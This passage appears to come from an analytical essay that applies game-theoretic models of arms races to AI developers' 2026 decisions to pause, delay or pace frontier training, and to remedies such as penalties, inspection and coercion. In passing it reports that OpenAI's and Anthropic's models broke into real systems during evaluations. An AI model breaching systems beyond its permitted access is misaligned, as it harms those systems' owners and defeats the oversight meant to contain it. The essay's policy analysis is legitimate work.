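Reports about OpenAI's internal organisation are also hard to interpret. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team still exists. If the report was right, OpenAI disbanded the team in July, the month of the break-in and weeks before it announced its pause.

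### Anthropic's delay

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Anthropic also paused some of its training environments in 2026, and the same doubts apply to this pause as to OpenAI's.

Anthropic's decision in November is more informative, because the company says no particular incident caused it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story on WPXI, reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that the company will extend it if safety has not improved enough by January.

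Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another or six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company, but only 12 to 23 percent of a six-to-twelve-month lead over a Chinese one.

A developer can delay one stage of its work and still progress quickly overall. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If such progress stopped for six weeks and ran at double speed for the rest of the year, the year would still bring about 1.8 times as much progress as the one before. According to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), an article on the Bulgarian site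 Actualno, both Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing frontier models while they slowed their development. Anthropic released two in November.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports two other steps. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, many of them from the teams that train its models, and is moving more than a hundred others. It is testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new leading model in research meant to make the next generation more capable. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on all frontier developers, so the wait Anthropic is testing alone is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its rivals had to accept it too.

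That difference is what one would expect of a moderate that can choose how much to hold back, rather than only whether to race or restrain itself. It holds back a little on its own and offers to hold back more if others are required to as well. However, a company that wanted to slow its rivals would make the same offer, and it would lose little from a short trial.

Amodei's own explanation does not settle which type of developer Anthropic is. He says that stopping AI development is "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. A moderate would treat a rival's victory as a reason to go on, and so would a developer that thought only its own side's victory was safe, but an unconditional restrainer would not. Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. If he means this, the company's decisions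 do not depend only on its rivals.

Money and politics could explain some of the timing. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and Amodei announced the delay 11 days later. Before the sale, the company had repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. A wish to please buyers before the sale could have affected when the announcement came, but it can't explain the announcement itself, which came after the sale. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. One day's price has many causes, but the rise is a reason not to assume that companies lose investors' support when they visibly show restraint.

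Anthropic also faced outside pressure. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that voters showed in the midterm elections that they were unhappy about AI. The Bulgarian article links to a report of a lawsuit seeking to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing AI. A company that expects new laws or a trial has reason to look careful, whatever its preferences.

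Anthropic's wider strategy is a "race to the top", in which it competes at the frontier and tries to get companies to compete on safety. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi objects that this leads others to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as well as towards better practices. He also thinks the practices at Anthropic's "top" are still far from good enough.

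Amodei offers some evidence that good practices spread. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. As in Han and colleagues' simulations, developers copy what succeeds, which in this case is a safety practice. But this depends on recruits caring about safety, and it works best for practices that are easy to copy. A rival could adopt a popular safety practice without slowing down.

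### Offers to slow down together

Two months earlier, Amodei (2026) had made the general case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Fudenberg and Koh record that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a "Pacing the Frontier" letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need.

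An executive can offer support of this kind without giving anything up, so it reveals little about a developer's type. Altman went further and pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to let independent evaluators work inside the company. A promise to match is a conditional strategy, like playing safe after the other player has done so. It shows a willingness to accept one constraint alongside a rival, but not what OpenAI would do if Anthropic withdrew or a third company refused.

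OpenAI made a broader offer at the end of November, a few hours after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to InfoCom, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove their safeguards were adequate before a model passed a set level of capability. OpenAI argues that common standards would let development continue without disadvantaging more careful companies.

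That is the argument one would expect from a moderate developer that objects to restraint mainly because it might have to act alone. The proposal is less specific about what would give a moderate confidence, and it leaves open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI wants to base them partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories. The measure also misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, so a developer could make its models more capable while staying within a limit based only on perplexity.

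Critics object to these offers for opposite reasons. Fudenberg and Koh cite some who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Experts quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* argue that Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances.

A rule that slows every developer equally preserves the existing order, so a leader might support it because it fears disaster or because it wants to stay ahead. Its support is therefore weak evidence of which type it is. An offer to slow down would be more revealing if it meant giving up some of the developer's lead. Anthropic's delay does this to a small extent if its rivals keep going.

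### Governments as rivals and referees

A government could act as the common power that Hobbes thought people needed, and force all the developers in its territory to hold back. The United States had not done so by the end of November 2026. Stanton reports that legislation had largely stalled because President Trump had dismissed calls for regulation and Republicans in Congress had mostly followed him. Democrats were due to take control of both houses in January 2027, and their leaders supported legislation, though it might still meet resistance from the White House. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

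Trump's position does not show what he would do if he were sure that China would hold back. Someone who thinks the danger is small would oppose regulation, and so would someone who fears the danger but expects China to race. The United States is also not a single player. Its policy could change in January because different people would control Congress, even if nobody in Washington had changed their mind.

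An American law would let American companies trust each other more, but its effect would be limited because it would not bind developers in other countries, such as China.

Amodei's estimate of the American lead suggests that American developers still have some room to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, safety advances at half of the companies' top speed. If every American developer slowed to that pace while Chinese developers continued at top speed, a lead of six months' progress would last a year, and a lead of twelve months' progress would last two years. The lead would disappear sooner if Chinese developers could copy American models or had more computing power than they do now.

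## Ways to limit the effect of a reckless minority

A long lead gives careful developers time, but it doesn't change what they stand to lose if a rival overtakes them. A remedy could change that loss, the gain from racing first, what developers know about each other, whether they expect to interact again, or whether anyone can stop a developer that will not stop itself.

### Losing less by falling behind

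In Baliga and Sjöström's arms-race game, the share of developers that races is μ/(c̄ − d + μ), where d is the loss from being left behind, μ is the gain from being ahead and c̄ is the highest cost of racing. With μ = 0.05, d = 1 and c̄ = 1.05, half of them race. Cutting d to 0.8 lowers the share to 17 percent, while halving μ lowers it only to 33 percent.

These figures come from applying the formula at one setting and are not published results. They also compare cuts of different sizes. Halving μ lowers it by 0.025, and lowering d by the same amount would leave 40 percent racing. A small cut in μ therefore reduces racing more than an equal cut in d, but d is much larger and can be cut by more.

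Cutting d also turns the calmest moderates into unconditional restrainers, because racing is now worse for them than being left behind. In the example, the share of unconditional restrainers rises from 5 to 24 percent. If c̄ were 0.9, there would be no unconditional restrainers before the cut, and everyone would race. Halving μ would not change that, but cutting d to 0.8 would reduce the share racing to a third.

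A company has less to fear from coming second if it has a claim on the winner's profits, and a state has less to fear if an ally promises to defend it. But the promise only helps if the state believes it. *Arms Races and War* (Balsgaard, 2016) models a weak state that distrusts its stronger ally and may therefore act against a threat alone.

Payments have a similar problem, as *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) explains. If a leading state offers to pay a laggard to stay out of a race, the laggard refuses because it foresees that the leader will have no reason to keep paying once the laggard is too far behind to race effectively. A single payment in advance also fails, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

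Sharing technology can work where payments fail, because it lets the laggard resume racing if the leader breaks the agreement. It can also work when neither side can perfectly check that the other is complying. But if the prize for coming first is large, sharing works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is too far behind cannot pressure the leader into a deal.

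The model for this bargain is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers share civilian technology with states that give up nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries could build such weapons but only nine have. They acknowledge that alliances also contributed to this restraint, and that some critics think civilian help has spread weapons technology. This concern is greater for AI because the same system can often do both harmless and dangerous work.

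Less hostility between rivals would also help. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a strategic model of races for risky technologies, a laggard whose rival is only moderately hostile uses a risky technology only if it catches up. All these measures work on moderates, but a dominator wants to be ahead, so a share of someone else's success is a poor substitute.

### Talk that calms and talk that frightens

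Talking is easier than sharing technology, but unconditional racers have as much reason as moderates to sound peaceful. Suppose two developers can each make a non-binding announcement, "Dove" or "Hawk", before they choose. If unconditional racers said Hawk and everyone else said Dove, anyone who heard Hawk would race in self-defence, so the unconditional racers would say Dove too.

Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless found an equilibrium in which the messages carry information. It divides developers into three groups by their cost of racing:

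- The *very tough* have the lowest costs and include all the unconditional racers. They plan to race against any dove, so they say Dove to make their rivals hold back.
- The *fairly tough* are moderates with slightly higher costs. They care most about doing the same as their rival, and they say Hawk.
- The *peaceable* have the highest costs. They say Dove and mean it.

If both developers say Hawk, both restrain, because only moderates say Hawk. If one says Hawk and the other says Dove, both race. If both say Dove, peaceable developers restrain and very tough developers race.

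A moderate player does better to call itself a hawk, even though this gets it into a race with every dove, because it then knows what its rival will do and can have peace with other hawks. If it said Dove and restrained, a very tough rival might leave it behind. If it said Dove and raced, it would gain a little from surprising peaceable rivals but would also have to race against the hawks.

The peaceable benefit because these nervous moderates no longer say Dove, which leaves a gap in the chain through which fear spreads.

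Suppose costs run evenly from 0 to 0.9, d is 1, and one developer in 900 is an unconditional racer. Solving Baliga and Sjöström's equations for this case gives a population that is 8.5 percent very tough, 1.2 percent fairly tough and 90.3 percent peaceable. Both developers restrain in about 82 percent of pairs, whereas without talk everybody would race. But a peaceable developer that hears Dove still faces an 8.6 percent chance that its rival will race, which the most nervous peaceable developers can barely tolerate. If they overestimated that chance even slightly, the chain would start again.

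Talk also fails when racers are common, because a dovish message is too likely to come from a racer. When 5.6 percent of developers race unconditionally, both developers show restraint in at most 44 percent of pairs. If more than about 9.6 percent do, the equations have no solution. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that a mediator might help where direct talk fails, but they leave the question open.

Baliga and Sjöström regard an unenforceable treaty as the same kind of talk, and they find all three strategies in history. They call Britain's 1912 attempt to avoid a naval race with Germany sincerely dovish. Hitler was an insincere dove in 1935, when he agreed to limit his fleet to 35 percent of Britain's without intending to comply. Ronald Reagan talked like a hawk about the Soviet Union and later concluded successful arms control talks. Baliga and Sjöström chose these cases to illustrate the theory,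 so the cases don't test it, though Hitler's does show the risk that peaceable players take when they trust dovish talk.

The equilibrium works only if some developers are willing to say Hawk, but the rival AI executives who backed a slower pace in September 2026 were all in effect saying Dove.

An outsider's talk can instead spread fear, as Baliga and Sjöström's extremist does. Suppose the extremist wants developer A to race, and knows A's cost of racing but not developer B's. Let costs run up to 1.2, with μ = 0.05 and d = 1, so that 20 percent of developers would race without an extremist.

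The extremist speaks out only when A would otherwise hold back but is nervous enough to race after a provocation. B knows this and takes the provocation as proof that A will race. B therefore races unless it is an unconditional restrainer, so after a provocation it races 83 percent of the time, and A races in self-defence. Even when the extremist is silent, B races 52 percent of the time. Overall, A races about 70 percent of the time and B about 60 percent.

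Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped spark the Second Intifada. The extremist has influence only because it knows something about A that B does not. If B could see A's type for itself, B would learn nothing new from the extremist's statement.

### What inspectors should reveal

A developer can also hide its progress. Fudenberg and Koh extend their pacing model to firms that deploy their internal models after a delay of L and keep them hidden until then. If safety advances at speed g, a firm that secretly races at speed 1 instead of pacing gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. The rival then races too, but it never catches up.

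Pacing can survive a delay of any length if the effective hazard is high enough, but only a short delay if the hazard is intermediate. If the hazard is too low, pacing cannot survive even with no delay. The table applies their formula with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, as before, and a discount rate of 3, and assumes a constant hazard above the safety threshold.

| Hazard | Longest delay that still allows pacing |
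|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |

The time units are arbitrary, so these delays do not convert into months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, such as METR, could shorten the delay by reporting on internal work before deployment. Their model probably understates the value of embedded evaluators, because it assumes that an AI system poses no danger until the firm deploys it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so embedded evaluators might also catch dangers that arise before release.

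Secrecy is a bigger problem when a firm that stops cannot start again. The same two economists study this case in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). When the risk is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival does. If the firms cannot monitor each other well, they end up in a *war of attrition*, in which each waits for the other to give up first.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that a race is safer when rivals know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, except in highly *decisive* races, where a small lead almost guarantees victory. In the paper's model, two states each choose once how much performance to give up for safety. The winner then uses the technology, and if its safety measures fail, the disaster harms both. States that learn they are far apart in capability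 compete less, while those that learn they are close cut safety to win.

Let Δ be the gap in capability and η the *enmity*, meaning how much a state loses if its rival wins without a disaster, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the most decisive case, where the smallest lead wins, and if the gap is public, the leader's level of safety is Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1. With η = 0.9, a gap of 0.9 makes the leader completely safe, while a gap of 0.3 leaves a 67 percent chance of disaster. Halving η cuts that chance to 33 percent, so reducing the loss from being overtaken helps here too.

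A false belief about the gap can also cause a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production in the 1950s, perhaps hoping that the United States would give up. The Americans believed they were far behind and built faster. By the time they learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Sputnik's public success made the United States hurry its own satellite into orbit, as the model predicts for close rivals. The paper gives one main case for each combination of gap and information, which is enough to illustrate the theory but not to test it.

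Fudenberg and Koh are more favourable to openness than Emery-Xu and colleagues because the firms in their model can respond to what they see. The states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model each make a single choice, so neither can reward the other's restraint. For AI, this suggests that inspectors should check whether each developer is keeping to an agreed pace and maintaining its safeguards. Publishing a precise ranking of capabilities might do harm if two developers learned from it that they were almost level.

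Baliga and Sjöström describe another case in which inspections can backfire. A major power considers attacking a small country that may have dangerous weapons. A fearful power attacks when the country seems likely to be armed, and a greedy one attacks when it seems likely to be unarmed. For example, the greedy type might attack if the chance that the country is armed is below 30 percent, and the fearful type if it is above 60 percent. A country that keeps this chance at 40 percent and reveals nothing is then safe from both. Inspectors would establish whether the country was armed, and one of the two types would then attack.

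The same could happen to a lagging developer. Proof that it was weak might encourage an opportunist to race, while proof that it was strong might frighten a moderate. Partial improvements in information can also do harm. In a bargaining model that Balsgaard wrote with Thomas Jensen, complete information prevents war, but a somewhat more accurate signal of the other side's willingness to fight sometimes makes war more likely.

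### Fear of setting off a race

Balsgaard repeats Baliga and Sjöström's arms-race game indefinitely and lets each side see what the other did in every round. Everyone who restrains in the first round keeps restraining until somebody races. After that, everyone except the unconditional restrainers races forever.

When the game repeats, a developer that wants to race while its rival holds back must weigh the gain against an endless race afterwards, which it likes less than joint restraint. Fear of that race restrains even some types that would race in a single game whatever their rival did.

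The table applies Balsgaard's formula with costs spread evenly from 0 to 1 and μ = 0.05, so 5 percent of developers would be unconditional racers in a single game. Each round counts 90 percent as much as the one before.

| Unconditional restrainers | Share racing in a single game | Share racing in the first of many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 1.5% |

Players who always hold back reduce racing when the game is played once but increase it when the game is repeated, because anyone who races against them escapes retaliation. Balsgaard therefore warns states against giving up nuclear weapons regardless of what others do. This warning deserves less weight than the benefit of repetition, because in the example, adding players who always hold back raises the share of players who race by less than one percentage point, and nearly everyone still holds back.

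Fudenberg and Koh find that a similar threat can sustain pacing between two firms. When the hazard is low enough for mutual racing to be a credible threat, pacing can last if and only if each firm always does at least as well when both pace as when both race.

The threat works only if future rounds matter enough. In Balsgaard's model, the next round must count more than half as much as the present one. If the first developer to reach some capability could shut out all the others, there would be no later round in which to retaliate. Retaliation also punishes the moderates, and one false accusation could end restraint permanently. The threat would not deter a dominator that preferred an endless race to joint restraint.

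Balsgaard suggests that this fear explains why so few states have nuclear weapons. Forecasters in the 1960s expected 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the end of the 1970s, but there were only nine in 2015. Stafford and Trager use much the same record to support technology sharing. The record fits both explanations, so it is weak evidence for either.

### Stopping a developer that will not stop

Some developers might race despite all of this, and the remaining option is coercion. Its mildest form is a penalty for racing. In the population where half of developers race, a penalty of 0.025 on everyone who races cuts the share to 25 percent. Reducing μ by the same amount cuts it to 33 percent. The penalty works better because it also discourages developers from racing out of fear. A penalty of 0.05 removes all the unconditional racers, and racing stops. But the model assumes that no developer has a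 negative cost of racing, and a dominator that enjoyed racing might have one.

A stronger authority could halt the work itself. Hobbes's answer to the conqueror was a common power that everyone would fear, and such a power would help the moderates even if it sometimes failed. If it stopped half of reckless developers before they did any harm, a moderate with a trust threshold of 80 percent could tolerate a 40 percent chance that its rival is reckless, instead of 20 percent.

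Governments already have some of the tools. Stafford and Trager mention export controls on technology and data, limits on academic collaboration and, in countries such as the United States, the power to nationalise technologies important to security. Cutting off the supply of advanced chips would be more direct, since only a few companies make them. A developer could still use the chips it already had, though. Cutting off private capital would do little to stop a state-backed developer.

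Exclusion does not always stop a determined state. When South Africa refused to let inspectors into its reactors, the United States stopped exporting nuclear fuel to it. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, South Africa still assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had five more by 1990.

No common authority can coerce the United States or China. Fudenberg and Koh cite proposals to sustain cooperation between the two countries through threats to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. Such threats might deter an open race, but each side would have to judge from outside whether the other was cheating, and a false alarm could lead to an attack. Balsgaard summarises a 2014 model by Debs and Monteiro in which the threat of preventive war can deter a state from building nuclear weapons, but uncertainty sometimes leads to war against a state that never intended to build any.

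### Objections to coercion

An authority strong enough to stop any developer could abuse its power. It might favour its friends, or halt private work while secretly racing itself. Hobbes thought that even a bad sovereign did less harm than having none. Locke compared accepting absolute power for this reason to escaping from foxes by letting lions eat you. The objection is strongest when the enforcer is a government that wants advanced AI for its own army.

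One reply is that the authority needs far less power than Hobbes's sovereign. The law could let it halt only specified kinds of dangerous work. One body could inspect, another could decide, and courts could overrule both. These limits would reduce the risk of abuse but also slow the authority down, which could matter if a racer were close to finishing.

Critics of government intervention warn that incumbents might also profit from coercion, because strict rules can keep newcomers out. If developers expect the rules to freeze the existing order, they have more to lose from being behind when the rules take effect. This raises d and gives moderates a reason to race before then.

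The danger can be real even if some companies would profit from a rule against it, but their profit is a reason to design the rule carefully. The authority could apply the strictest tests to the most capable systems, whoever owns them, and admit any newcomer that passes. Requiring leaders to share some of their gains would make being an incumbent less valuable and also lower d.

Finally, developers and governments could use the label "reckless" against their rivals. In the earlier example, where one developer in ten is reckless and every developer races, an authority that punished one at random would punish a moderate nine times out of ten.

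The authority would do better to judge conduct, and to use force only after offering everyone a joint halt that it could credibly enforce. Suppose that 95 percent of moderates accepted the offer and every reckless developer refused. The chance that a developer that refused was reckless would then be:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 69 percent

The acceptance rate is invented, but refusing a credible joint halt would be much better evidence of recklessness than racing when no such halt is on offer. About three in ten of the developers that refused would still be moderates, perhaps because they did not trust the authority to stop their rivals. Before using force, the authority could offer them different inspectors or proof that their rivals had stopped.
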